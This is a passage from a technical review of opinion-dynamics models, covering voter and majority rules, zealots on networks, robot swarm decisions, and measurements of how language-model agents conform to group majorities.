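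The pair approximation also cannot explain the rewiring test. In the q-voter model with independence, agents mostly follow small unanimous groups of neighbours but sometimes choose on their own. *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation* notes that the average degree is the only network feature that matters in the pair approximation for this model. Ramirez and colleagues include more detail in their version, such as the average of 1/k over all agents, where k is the degree. Rewiring changes none of these quantities, so each version would make the same prediction after 0, 20 and 500 steps.

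In *Pair approximation for the q-voter model with independence on complex networks*, Jędrzejewski (2016) found that the method agreed best with simulations on networks with a large average degree and weak clustering, meaning that an agent's neighbours are rarely linked to each other. Rings with low m have neither property.

### Language competition on sparse networks and lattices

*Agent Based Models of Language Competition* (Vazquez, Castelló and San Miguel, 2010) models two competing languages and shows how much the pair approximation can add on a random network, and where it stops working. Each agent uses one language at a time and switches to the other with probability s σ^a, where s is the other language's prestige, σ is the share of neighbours using it, and a is a parameter called volatility. The two prestige values add up to 1.

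Raising the parameter a has the opposite effect to raising pooling error. When a is below 1, agents switch readily even if few neighbours use the other language, which keeps both languages in use, much as a high α does. When a is above 1, agents rarely join a minority, so the more widespread language tends to win. Prestige resembles quality, except that it changes how readily agents switch rather than how often their neighbours vote.

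When everyone can hear everyone, the two languages coexist if a is below 1, while for a above 1, which one survives depends on the starting shares. The more prestigious language always takes over only when a = 1.

On sparse networks, there are values of a for which only the more prestigious language can establish itself from a single speaker. Vazquez and colleagues simulated 100,000 agents, each with three randomly chosen neighbours, and gave the languages prestige values of 0.6 and 0.4. They ran each setting 100,000 times, starting with a single speaker of one language among speakers of the other. They found this result for a between about 0.30 and 1.85.

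The range follows in part from a calculation that treats neighbours as independent. A lone speaker of the favoured language gives it up at a rate of 0.4, and each of its three neighbours adopts it at a rate of 0.6 × (1/3)^a. The language spreads if the neighbours' combined rate, 1.8 × (1/3)^a, is greater than 0.4, which means a is below 1.37. The same argument for the other language gives a threshold of 0.63.

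| Method (prestige 0.6 and 0.4) | Favoured language always wins for a between |
|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone | only at a = 1 |
| Three neighbours, treated as independent | 0.63 and 1.37 |
| Three neighbours, simplified pair approximation | 0.28 and 1.61 |
| Three neighbours, simulations | about 0.30 and 1.85 |

The third row uses the stability formula of Vazquez and colleagues, simplified by fixing the degree of clustering at its value in the voter model. With this clustering, even when a language is almost extinct, on average only half of the three neighbours of each of its speakers use the other language, instead of all three. Clustering therefore accounts for most of the extra range. The researchers also solved the full pair equations numerically, and the results agreed with the simulations.

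The pair approximation no longer describes the process well on square lattices. Speakers of the same language form large domains, so the languages of agents several links apart depend on one another. Vazquez and colleagues instead treated the local balance of languages as varying smoothly across the lattice, which shows how domains grow. When a is above 1, curved boundaries straighten and small domains shrink, while at a = 1 the boundaries wander at random, as they do on the two-neighbour ring with equally good options.

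With unequal prestige, coexistence was even harder to maintain on lattices than on random networks with few links. The effect is clearest in a version of the model with bilingual speakers. With equal prestige, the languages coexisted when the parameter *a* was below 0.63 if everyone was connected, below about 0.3 on random networks with three neighbours each, and below about 0.16 on square lattices.

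Vazquez and colleagues offer an explanation much like the boundary argument for rings. In a fully connected population, minority-language speakers are in contact with everyone and keep getting others to switch. When links are few, many majority-language speakers have no contact with the minority. They form domains in which nobody switches, and these can grow until they fill the network.

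## Whether fewer links lead to better choices

Reina and colleagues conclude from their simulations on scale-free networks that less connected groups decide more accurately. In swarm robotics, the University of Sheffield's *Less chat can help robots make better decisions* makes the general claim that swarms decide better when they communicate less. Fuady, Tarapore and Soorati (2025), in *SubCDM*, list a shorter communication range and lower connectivity among the known ways to make swarms more efficient.

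"Fewer links" can mean a lower average degree, a lower minimum degree, longer paths between agents or, for robots, a shorter communication range. These do not always change together. Rewiring the ring shortened its paths and made groups less accurate without changing any agent's degree. Shortening the communication range of a robot swarm lowers degrees, lengthens paths and may split the swarm into groups that cannot communicate with each other. A lower average degree also does not always help. Majority voters facing a hard choice do better with four neighbours than with three, because ties can occur only with an even number of neighbours, and the quality of the options can break them.

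### Escaping from a shared bad choice

Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Opinion Dynamics*, asked how long a group takes to abandon an inferior opinion that everyone holds at the start. At each step, one random agent updates its opinion. With probability s it adopts the superior opinion, whatever its neighbours hold. Otherwise it follows either the majority rule, with a coin toss for ties, or the voter model. An opinion's quality affects the outcome only through s, and all votes count equally.

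Outright adoption never stops, so the group always ends on the superior opinion, and the results are about how long it takes to get there. However, a group that takes longer than any practical deadline has in effect chosen wrongly.

Under the voter model, the network hardly matters. An agent still holds the inferior opinion only if that opinion traces back to the start through an unbroken chain of copying. Each sweep breaks the chain with probability about s, so after t sweeps an agent still holds the inferior opinion with probability e^(−st) on any network. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues proved that all N agents switch within (2/s) ln N sweeps with probability at least 1 − 1/N. For 500 agents and s = 0.1, this bound is 124 sweeps.

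Under the majority rule, the time can be enormous. If s = (1 − ε)/2 for some ε between 0 and 1, and every agent has at least d neighbours, the expected number of single-agent updates is at least

e^(ε²d/6) / (6N).

The proof follows the neighbourhood of one agent. Until at least half of some agent's neighbours hold the superior opinion, each agent that updates adopts that opinion with probability exactly s. If k of an agent's d neighbours hold it, k rises with probability (d − k)s/N per step and falls with probability k(1 − s)/N, so it fluctuates around sd, well below d/2. To reach d/2, k must make a net gain of at least εd/6 over a final range in which a rise is at most 1 − ε times as likely as a fall. Each attempt to cross this range succeeds with probability at most e^(−ε²d/6). N appears in the denominator because any of the N agents might be the first to see a majority.

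When an agent has few neighbours, two or three outright adoptions can form a local majority by chance, but chance majorities almost never form among hundreds of neighbours. On a complete graph of 500 agents with s = 0.1, the bound is about 9 × 10¹⁶ sweeps.

The bound is loose, however. For the same N and s, it exceeds a single sweep only if every agent has more than about 130 neighbours, so it cannot show whether ten neighbours are better than twenty. It also depends only on the minimum degree, which guarantees a slow switch when it is high but does not guarantee a fast one when it is low. For example, attaching one agent by a single link to a complete graph makes the bound useless, but the rest of the group remains just as stuck.

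### How much the pooling error matters

Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also proved that the majority rule is fast on a cycle, a ring in which everyone has two neighbours. The group switches within a number of updates of order N ln N. But on a cycle the majority rule is identical to the voter model. An agent that follows the majority of its two neighbours and tosses a coin on a tie adopts each opinion as often as one that copies a random neighbour. The cycle result is therefore a special case of the voter model theorem and does not show that sparse links help majority voters.

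To see what happens between the cycle and the complete graph, one can add outright adoption to the heterogeneous mean-field model. Let G(a) be the probability that an agent with k neighbours adopts the superior opinion from their votes when a share a of the group holds it. Then

da/dt = s + (1 − s)G(a) − a.

The group gets stuck if this rate reaches zero before everyone has switched. The table gives the value of s above which this does not happen in networks where all agents have the same degree. The calculation, which is not from the paper, replaces the exact majority rule with the pooling-error formula and counts all votes equally.

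| Pooling error α | 2 neighbours | 4 neighbours | 10 neighbours | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With exact majority voting, agents that hear everyone need a bias more than four times as strong as agents with four neighbours do. The threshold for four neighbours is 1/9, the same as Mukhopadhyay found for three votes. At α = 0.5 both thresholds are much lower, and at α = 1 the network makes no difference, in agreement with the theorem. More links therefore hinder better choices only to the extent that agents amplify majorities.

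Real networks can do better than these thresholds. In preliminary experiments on the Petersen graph, which has ten agents with three neighbours each, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues found that the switch became slow only when s was about 0.01. Chance can easily push such a small group past a balance point.

They proved that majority-rule groups switch in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a power of N, on two other kinds of sparse network: trees in which no agent has more than about ln N links, and collections of separate, fully connected groups of at most about ln N agents. A low maximum degree does not seem to be enough for fast switching in general, and their experiments suggest a more complicated dependence on the degree distribution. Dense networks also switch quickly when s is above 1/2, because outright adoption alone soon gives large neighbourhoods a majority for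 the superior option.

### A threshold on networks with one-way links

The number of links matters differently in the model of Capannoli and colleagues. In this model, an agent needs two favourable votes to adopt a new opinion, and an outside influence makes each vote appear favourable with probability p. The threshold for p is one half on the complete graph.

For random networks with one-way links, the threshold depends on a single number, ϱ. To calculate it, take one divided by the number of agents that each agent listens to, and average this over all agents, weighting each by how many others listen to it. The threshold then simplifies to

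p_c = √(1 − ϱ) / (1 + √(1 − ϱ)).

Below p_c, a fixed share of the agents keeps the old opinion for a long time. This share is

(1 − p² / ((1 − p)²(1 − ϱ))) × (1 − p²(λ − ϱ)/(1 − ϱ)),

where λ is the unweighted average of the same quantity.

The proof traces opinions backwards in time. An agent's present opinion depends on the two votes it last sampled, which depend on earlier votes, and so on. If the outside influence altered both votes, that line of dependence ends. If it altered one, the line continues to the other neighbour. If it altered neither, the line usually splits in two. The agent still holds the old opinion only if at least one line reaches back to the start, when everyone held it. Large random networks look like trees around most agents, so the lines multiply like a family tree. The average number of lines after each update is

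2(1 − p) − ϱ(1 − p)²,

and the lines die out if this is 1 or less.

The second term arises because agents sample neighbours with replacement, so an agent that listens to d others samples the same neighbour twice on a fraction 1/d of its turns and then hears only one opinion. If agents always sampled two different neighbours, the term would vanish and the threshold would be one half for any degrees. Fewer links therefore help the new opinion in this model only because agents sometimes copy a single neighbour, as in the voter model.

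The effect is also small. Every agent listens to at least two others, so ϱ is at most one half and p_c lies between 0.41 and 0.50.

Capannoli and colleagues compared two networks of 10,000 agents with the same average number of links. In the first, every agent listened to six others and had six listeners. In the second, half the agents listened to two others and had ten listeners, while the other half listened to ten and had two listeners. The threshold is 0.477 for the first network and 0.429 for the second. At p = 0.45, about 20% of agents in the first network should keep the old opinion, while all agents in the second should abandon it. The simulations matched these predictions, which could not have been made from the average number of links alone.

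The theorem does not determine how long the group takes to reach full consensus. Capannoli and colleagues conjecture that the time is proportional to ln N at or above the threshold and exponential in N below it.

### Robots that have to change their minds

Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021), in *When less is more*, tested a similar situation with 50 Kilobots in an arena one metre square. The robots all agreed at first on a site of quality 0.6, and then a site of quality 0.8 appeared. Robots that found a new site could compare it with their own and switch. They broadcast more often for better sites.

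With a communication range of 10 cm, the swarm moved to the better site in all six runs. When an augmented-reality system relayed every message to every robot, the swarm did not do so reliably. The results differed in the same way in 100 simulations of each condition. In simpler simulations with site qualities of 0.7 and 0.8, no fully connected swarm of more than ten robots adapted.

Talamali and colleagues attribute this to competition between votes. A robot with m neighbours acts on only one of their m messages, so each neighbour has a 1/m chance of influencing it. But the robot also has m listeners, so competition cannot be the whole explanation. In the weighted voter model the two effects nearly cancel, and a rare better option gains more supporters than it loses whenever robots have more than one neighbour.

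The robots' response to a conflicting message probably matters more. They used cross-inhibition, so a robot that heard a vote for another site stopped broadcasting and set off to inspect it. While it travelled, a newer message could redirect it every two seconds. In a fully connected swarm, most of these messages favour the old site, so the robot usually ends up back there. Its behaviour is closer to following the majority of many votes than to copying a single vote. With a short communication range, the robot hears fewer messages on the way and has a better chance of reaching the new site.

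Their equations also predict that long-range communication prevents adaptation when robots switch directly, without cross-inhibition. In these equations, the number of robots that one broadcaster can recruit levels off as the number of potential recruits increases, which puts a small minority at a disadvantage. The weighted voter model has no such disadvantage. Talamali and colleagues used cross-inhibition in both their simulations of communication range and their robots, so those results do not show which prediction is correct for direct switching.

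In repeat simulations, the robots used a local majority rule instead of random copying. Swarms with fewer links again adapted more often, as expected from the theorem for majority voters. However, very short ranges slowed adaptation, and an intermediate number of neighbours gave the best results. In a separate test, information itself spread fastest when all robots were connected.

*Self-Organized Discrimination of Resources* describes the same difficulty in a different robot system, where ten robots gathered at the only available resource and then moved to a better one that appeared five minutes later. In simulations, the time they needed grew exponentially with the number of robots. The study varied group size rather than links, so it shows only that larger groups can find it harder to leave a settled choice.

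### Robots that have to pool what they find

In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about communication. They placed up to 35 Kilobots in a circular arena with a radius of 20 cm. The two sites had fixed qualities of 7 and 10, which set how many time steps a robot advertised each site before becoming uncommitted and choosing again.

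An uncommitted robot commits to site j with probability

(1 − λ)π_j + λf_j.

Here π_j is the probability that a robot discovers site j on its own, f_j is the share of robots it hears advertising the site, and λ is now the weight it gives to others. The researchers counted a consensus as strong when the better site had more than twice as many supporters as the worse one.

Swarms of 35 robots did almost as well as fully connected ones. Support for the better site fell as the researchers reduced the number of robots in the same arena, and the smallest swarms did not reach a strong consensus at any of the three tested values of λ. In simulations with motionless robots, a shorter range had the same effect, and small isolated clusters could keep supporting the worse site for a long time.

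According to the model's mean-field equation, with π_j = 0.3 for both sites and λ = 0.9, a fully connected swarm should settle with 82% of the robots on the better site and 7% on the worse one. If the robots never communicated, 20% would settle on the better site and 14% on the worse one, and most would be uncommitted.

The swarm needs enough contacts for information to cross it. At this density, motionless robots form one large connected network once their range exceeds about 6.5 cm. Moving robots need only about 3.75 cm, slightly more than the width of a Kilobot, when their contacts are counted over a time step of 8.2 seconds. The physical evidence is limited, with five to ten runs per setting, but it agrees with simulations of the same robots.

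### Why the two robot studies disagree

The difference in starting states cannot by itself explain the results. Talamali and colleagues began with agreement on the worse site, whereas March-Pons and colleagues began with the robots about evenly divided. But the equations in *Consensus formation and relative stimulus perception in quality-sensitive, interdependent agent systems* (March-Pons, Ferrero and Miguel, 2024) have only one stable outcome when the sites differ in quality and robots can discover both, so starting every robot on the worse site would delay the decision but not change it.

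Differences in the update rules explain more of the conflict. In the model of March-Pons and colleagues, robots give up a site when their advertising time runs out, however many others disagree. Each site then gains recruits in proportion to its support. A large majority cannot suppress a small minority, so hearing more robots gives each robot a more accurate picture of the swarm. With cross-inhibition, a majority makes its opponents abandon their site, and hearing more robots strengthens that pressure. Zakir and colleagues found that the same pressure helps a divided swarm unite, so cross-inhibition can be useful in one task and harmful in the other.

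The studies also compared having a few contacts per robot with different alternatives. In the swarm of Talamali and colleagues, a robot with a range of 10 cm had about 1.5 neighbours at any moment, estimated from the area its signal covered. In the experiment by March-Pons and colleagues, an uncommitted robot detected 2.9 others per time step on average. Both swarms did well, but Talamali and colleagues compared this with hearing all 49 others, while March-Pons and colleagues compared it with hearing even fewer. March-Pons and colleagues suggest that limited links could be an advantage when the options change.

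Long-distance links similarly help in some cases and hurt in others. *Adaptive Foraging in Dynamic Environments Using Scale-Free Interaction Networks* compares networks of nearby robots with networks that constantly rewire. According to the paper, rewiring gives a robot a more representative sample of the swarm's opinions. This helps a swarm that needs to combine scattered findings. Under a majority rule, however, it puts a few robots that have just discovered a better option at a disadvantage, because almost all the robots in a representative sample disagree with them.

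### Which rules benefit from fewer links

For majority voters, the claim that fewer links lead to better choices holds only in a limited form. When all agents have many neighbours, a group that shares a bad choice can remain stuck with it. The group can escape more easily if every agent has only a few neighbours. A lower average degree does not reliably have this effect, because most agents may still have many neighbours. At very low degrees, the result may also depend on how agents settle ties.

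Majority voters also do well on rings. The overlap between neighbourhoods, which lets small clusters survive and grow, explains this better than the long paths in rings, which are probably not the cause.

The claim that fewer links lead to better choices does not hold in general for agents that copy one vote. When agents adopt an opinion outright, the better opinion wins in about the same time on any network. Otherwise, the mean-field model predicts agreement on the better option even when everyone hears everyone. Fewer links also do not help groups with a high pooling error avoid deadlock, as the deadlock region hardly changed in the scale-free simulations.

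A shorter communication range therefore helps mainly when robots follow majorities or suppress opposing opinions, and when a better option may appear after they have settled. If they recruit in proportion to support and abandon their choices spontaneously, a longer range improves the decision until the swarm is well connected. Under either kind of rule, a range so short that robots rarely meet slows the spread of a discovery or prevents a strong consensus.

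## Stubborn agents and well-connected positions

Njougouo and colleagues added zealots, agents that never change their opinion, to the pooling-error model. Every zealot holds B, the worse option, and votes at the same rate as any other supporter of B, so its neighbours cannot tell that it is a zealot. The other agents, called ordinary agents below, update their opinions as before.

Let ζ_k be the fraction of degree-k agents that are zealots. Since only ordinary agents can adopt A, the heterogeneous mean-field equation becomes

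d⟨a⟩/dt = Σ (k p_k/⟨k⟩)(1 − ζ_k) G_k − ⟨a⟩.

If everyone held A, each G_k would be 1 and the right-hand side would be −z, where z is the zealots' share of all link ends. This is negative, so full agreement on A is impossible. Njougouo and colleagues conclude that even the ordinary agents cannot all hold A. This holds for any positive α, because an agent with a zealot among its neighbours sometimes adopts B. But under the exact majority rule, the ordinary agents can all settle on A if none of their neighbourhoods has a majority of votes for B.

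Consensus on B remains possible and final. Chance can therefore eliminate A for good, but it can never eliminate B.

### Sixteen hubs or 150 low-degree agents

The simulations used the same set-up as the earlier runs without zealots, with 1,000 agents, Q = 0.9, an even start and 30 runs of 400,000 updates per setting. All the zealots were among the initial supporters of B. The agents formed a Barabási–Albert network, which grows one agent at a time, and each newcomer is more likely to link to agents that already have many links. Each newcomer made eight links, so the minimum degree was 8 and the average about 16.

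They first placed the zealots on agents with the lowest degree. Njougouo and colleagues found the following outcomes with 150 zealots:

| Pooling error α | No zealots | 150 low-degree zealots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all on A | all ordinary agents on A |
| 0.5 | all on A | all on B |
| 1 | all on A | all on B |
| 1.5 | evenly split | split, with fewer on A |

At α = 1, 128 zealots were enough to bring the whole group to B. At α = 1.5, the outcomes varied more from run to run as the number of zealots rose, but A always kept some support.

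A second set of simulations used at most 16 zealots and placed them on agents of degree 8, 15 to 25, 35 to 45, or at least 60. At α = 0.5 and α = 1, more agents ended on B when the zealots had more links. Njougouo and colleagues found consensus on B at α = 1 when all 16 zealots were on agents of degree 60 or more, and report a similar result at α = 0.5. At α = 1.5, the group split almost evenly wherever the zealots were placed.

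The number of links each group has explains most of this difference. The network has about 16,000 link ends. The 16 best-connected agents have about 1,700 of them, or 10.5%, by a standard estimate for Barabási–Albert networks. The 150 low-degree zealots have 1,200, or 7.5%. An ordinary agent is therefore more likely to hear one of the 16 hubs than one of the 150 low-degree zealots.

### Why copying is easy to capture

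On the complete graph, with a share ζ of zealots, the equation is

da/dt = (1 − ζ) P_α(x_A) − a,

where a is A's share of the whole group and x_A its weighted share, as before. For the weighted voter model, A's share settles at

a = 1 − ζ/(1 − Q),

or at zero if this is negative. With Q = 0.9, 5% zealots reduce A to half the group, and 10% eliminate it. When degrees vary, the zealots' share of link ends roughly takes the place of ζ, so the 16 hubs are just above the threshold.

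The 128 low-degree zealots are below it, with 6.4% of the link ends. The equation predicts that A ends up with about a third of the link ends, but the simulated groups agreed on B. The difference is probably due to chance, because a minority of that size can die out in a group of 1,000 and cannot return once it has.

The effect of a single zealot depends strongly on the pooling error. Suppose nearly everyone holds A, and let b be the share of ordinary agents holding B. During one sweep, supporters of B win over about αQ(b + ζ) of the group, while almost all of the ordinary ones switch back to A. The two flows balance when each zealot keeps

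αQ / (1 − αQ)

ordinary agents on B. This is 9 for the voter model at Q = 0.9, but less than 1 at α = 0.5.

The table gives these numbers for a complete graph with Q = 0.9. The last two columns are new calculations of the number of zealots needed to overcome A when half the group starts with A.

| Pooling error α | Ordinary agents held by each of a few zealots | Zealots needed to end A's majority | Zealots needed to eliminate A |
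|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no number below 50% | no number below 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 19% | 19% |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 9% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 5.9 | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 9 | 5% | 10% |
| 1.5 | no consensus on A | 1% | 40% |

The voter model is the most reliable rule without zealots because it lets small minorities influence the group, but this also makes it easy for zealots to take over. Majority voting suppresses small minorities, which protects the group against a few zealots. A group that is likely to start with too little support for A therefore does better with the voter model's copying rule, while one that may contain faulty or hostile members does better with something closer to majority voting.

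A group is easier to capture completely at α = 0.95 than under the voter model. With α = 0.95, 6% zealots can convert an evenly divided group entirely to B, because agents slightly amplify B's lead once A has lost its majority. The same number would still leave A with 40% under the voter model. At α = 1.5, A loses its majority almost immediately but is hard to eliminate, because agents give a small minority more influence than its share of the votes.

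Majority voters are also much less resistant to zealots when they hear only a sample of the votes. If each agent follows the majority of three random votes, 7% zealots are enough to move an evenly divided group to B at Q = 0.9. The immunity in the first row of the table holds only when agents hear the whole group.

*Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals* (Antonic, Zakir and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with models of well-mixed robot swarms. Robots that pooled many votes were generally faster and more robust to zealots than robots that copied one, but they had to process more messages. A swarm in which only some robots pooled votes could perform well with less communication.

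Antonic and colleagues assumed that zealots are malicious and broadcast as often as possible, even for the worse option. This assumption makes little difference when the choice is hard, but it matters when the choice is easy. In the voter model at Q = 0.5, zealots must make up half the group to eliminate A if they vote at the normal rate for B, but only a third if they vote at the full rate.

A larger difference in quality also lets the better option withstand more zealots. In the voter model, its margin against them is 1 − Q, which shrinks to 1% of the group at Q = 0.99. This fits the findings of *Robot swarm democracy* (2021), which studied swarms where informed agents counteract zealots for the worse option. The swarms chose well if there were not too many zealots, but they needed a larger proportion of informed agents when the options were very similar.

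### Mean-field predictions for hub zealots

To extend the result beyond one network, Njougouo and colleagues solved the heterogeneous mean-field equation for scale-free networks with a minimum degree of 8. They made every agent of degree 60 or more a zealot and compared this with making the same number of degree-8 agents zealots.

With Q = 0.9, an exponent γ of 2.5 and zealots on the hubs, B is the only stable outcome for α between 0.41 and 1.10. With the zealots on low-degree agents, the group can still reach near-agreement on A at α = 1. Above 1.10, A survives in a stable mixture with B. When A has few supporters left, their number can grow if α exceeds roughly Q/(1 − z), where z is the zealots' share of the link ends. This threshold is 1.10 if z is about 18%.

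Below α = 0.41, agreement on B is still stable, but so is a state with ⟨a⟩ between 0.5 and 1. Njougouo and colleagues take this to mean that a significant proportion of agents still hold B. However, ⟨a⟩ weights each agent by its number of links, and the zealots have many links. So at α = 0, almost all ordinary agents could hold A even with ⟨a⟩ well below 1.

The range in which B always wins disappears when γ exceeds about 3.31. Njougouo and colleagues attribute this to the more even distribution of links, but the number of zealots also falls, because agents of degree 60 or more make up about 5% of the group at γ = 2.5 and only about 1% at γ = 3.31. The calculation therefore does not show how much a more even network would protect against a fixed number of zealots.

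The critical exponent also depends on other parts of the set-up. In *Heterogeneous Mean-Field Analysis of Best-of-n Decision Making in Networks with Zealots* (2024), Njougouo, Carletti and colleagues used a minimum degree of 1 and placed zealots on agents with at least 100 links. Near α = 1, B then became the sole stable outcome only for exponents γ below about 2.33. At γ = 2.5, zealots on these hubs left the group divided.

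Njougouo and colleagues also found that quality matters. At γ = 3, zealots on agents of degree 60 or more can drive the group to B only if Q is above about 0.83. The figure caption has "below", but the text and the logic of the model support "above", since a clearly better option is harder to suppress.

They also compared the equation with simulations at γ = 3, using either 160 low-degree zealots or 22 hub zealots. The simulations matched the equation well except at a few settings with low-degree zealots, where the simulated groups ended on B although the equation also allowed a large majority for A. These groups had started with 60% on A, below the tipping share at those settings. Njougouo and colleagues expect that a higher starting share would have led to near-agreement on A.

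### The conditions behind majority voters' resistance

The 150 low-degree zealots had no effect at α = 0 partly because of the even start. On the complete graph, the tipping share for exact majority voters is the same whether or not B's supporters are zealots. At Q = 0.9 the tipping share is 47.4%, so A wins from an even start.

The safety margin is 2.6 percentage points at Q = 0.9 but only 0.25 at Q = 0.99, or between two and three agents in a group of 1,000. When the options are equally good, there is no margin, and zealots can tip an evenly divided group towards B.

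On other networks the margin can be larger. In the set-up with a minimum degree of 1, Njougouo and colleagues found that a group with α near 0 could agree on A with initial support of about 40% at γ = 2.5 and about 30% at γ = 3. At γ = 3.5, any initial support was enough. These values hardly depended on where the zealots were.

Even when agents are evenly split, though, one side can have more links. If the 16 best-connected agents in the Barabási–Albert network are zealots and the 500 supporters of A are spread randomly among the others, A starts with only about 45% of the link ends. The heterogeneous mean-field equation then predicts agreement on B even at α = 0. Njougouo and colleagues did not test this case, because they compared zealots of different degrees only at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

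Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied majority-rule voting between two equally good options, with stubborn agents on either side. On a complete graph, each ordinary agent follows the majority of itself and two sampled agents. If only one side has stubborn agents, the model's equation implies that the other side can keep a majority if it starts with a large enough lead and the stubborn agents make up less than about 17% of the group.

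When both sides have stubborn agents, neither outcome is final. With 20% of the group stubborn on each side, the equation has two stable states, in which either 13% or 87% of the ordinary agents support a given option. In a simulation of 100 agents, the group stayed near one of these states for a long time, then switched to the other, and later switched back.

### How much quality can compensate for zealots

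Njougouo and colleagues also asked whether a better option A could make up for the zealots' influence. They worked this out on the complete graph for α = 1.16, Q_A = 1 and Q_B = 0.9.

Without zealots, this group settles with 60% of its agents holding A. If 20% of the agents become zealots for B, A's share falls to 10%. For A to regain 60% of the whole group, three quarters of the ordinary agents must hold it. Under the pooling-error formula, an agent has a 75% chance of adopting A when A has about 78% of the votes. A's supporters cast that share of the votes if Q falls to 0.43, which means raising A's quality from 1 to about 2.08. In a simulation with these values, A's share returned to 60%.

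The required quality rises faster and faster with the number of zealots. It is about 1.4 for 10% zealots and 4.2 for 30%, and it becomes infinite at 40%, where A can have 60% only if every ordinary agent holds it. At this pooling error, that would require the zealots' votes to have no effect.

Njougouo and colleagues chose a pooling error above 1 because a group with a lower error would agree fully on A without zealots, and no level of quality can restore full agreement once zealots are present. A lower pooling error also makes it harder to reverse a capture. When A has only a few supporters left, their number can grow only if the new quality ratio is below α(1 − ζ). At α = 0.5 with 20% zealots, A must be more than 2.5 times as good as B. Under the exact majority rule, no improvement in quality lets a very small minority spread on a large complete graph.

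## Update rules measured in language-model agents and animal groups

An experiment can test the pooling-error curve's steepness near an even split when α is below 1 and its rule that an agent never leaves a unanimous group. The experimenter shows an agent many different splits of opinion and records how often it adopts each option. The results near 50% and near 100% matter most, because quite different curves can look alike in between.

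Language models suit this kind of test because an experimenter can describe a group in a text prompt, ask the model which option it supports, and repeat the question thousands of times.

### The tanh curve

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured the curve for ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. One agent at a time received a list of all the other agents and their current opinions, and replied with the opinion it supported. The two opinions were the letters k and z, neither better than the other, and the letters swapped roles at random to cancel any preference for one of them. The agents had no memory, and the prompt did not ask them to agree.

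Let m be the lead of the first option, its share of the group minus the other option's share. The agents adopted the first option with a probability of about

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The parameter β, the majority force, is 0 for an agent that tosses a coin and very large for one that follows the exact majority. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the curve, and it tended to side with the minority when the split was close.

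The table compares the curve with P_α for equally good options. At β = 3.75, the predicted convergence times match those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Share of votes | α = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.571 | 0.510 | 0.520 | 0.537 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.9994 |

At a share of 0.7 or 0.9, an agent with β = 2 is hard to distinguish from one with α = 0.5. At an even split, however, the tanh curve has slope β, while P_α is infinitely steep. Under the tanh curve, an agent can also leave a unanimous group, with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), which is 1.8% at β = 2. At β = 3.75 this happens about once in 1,800 turns, so it could easily go unseen in a short experiment.

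In the mean-field equation the lead changes at the rate tanh(βm) − m, so a small lead grows only if β is above 1. The group then keeps a lasting majority but doesn't reach full consensus, settling at 75% to 25% when β = 1.1 and at 93% to 7% when β = 1.5. A unanimous group of N agents loses about N e^(−2β) members per sweep, which is less than one if β exceeds ½ ln N. This threshold, which De Marzo and colleagues also derive from the size of random fluctuations, is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. With pooling error, by contrast, lowering α below 1 takes a large group straight from an even mixture to full consensus when the options are equally good.

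In groups of 50 that started evenly split, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs within ten sweeps, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. For most models, the majority force weakened and the threshold ½ ln N rose as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the two are equal, and estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents. Beyond the critical size, the group is deadlocked in the strict sense, meaning that the time to consensus grows exponentially with N.

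The critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may have different critical sizes.

In Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo says that every model followed the same mathematical law. The 2025 version of the study supports a weaker claim, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception and tanh did not fit the curve for Llama 3 70B under two of five prompt wordings.

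### Do agents misread long lists?

The majority force may be weaker in larger groups because of a pooling error, in which an agent misjudges which opinion is more common in a long list. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, tested this explanation on six models with the original prompt. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority perfectly at every list length, and DeepSeek-chat kept a steady majority force of about 1.9. The majority force of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B declined as the list grew. When Itkin added the exact vote count to the prompt, GPT-4o's decline disappeared. He concludes that the critical group size comes from the step in which an agent counts the opinions in the list.

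Two other tests complicate this account. De Marzo and colleagues asked their ten models to name the most frequent letter in a list. When the letters' shares were between 40% and 60%, the models were right 72% to 95% of the time, and accuracy did not fall sharply as the lists grew from 51 to 501 letters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which never reached consensus, did better on the longest lists than GPT-4 Turbo. Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, and its performance stayed about the same as the list grew.

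GPT-4o can therefore find the majority in a long list when asked to, but it seems to do so less reliably when asked which opinion to support. The vote count helped, perhaps by drawing the model's attention to the majority rather than by making up for an inability to read the list.

Itkin's critical sizes are not comparable with the earlier ones because they mark the point where β falls to 1, at which even a partial majority disappears. His figure for GPT-4o is therefore about 900 instead of 80. A single β may also be too simple. Itkin reports that agents always followed a 75% majority, whatever the length of the list, but with β = 1.9, his value for DeepSeek-chat, the tanh curve predicts that they would do so only 87% of the time.

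### Preferred options and better options

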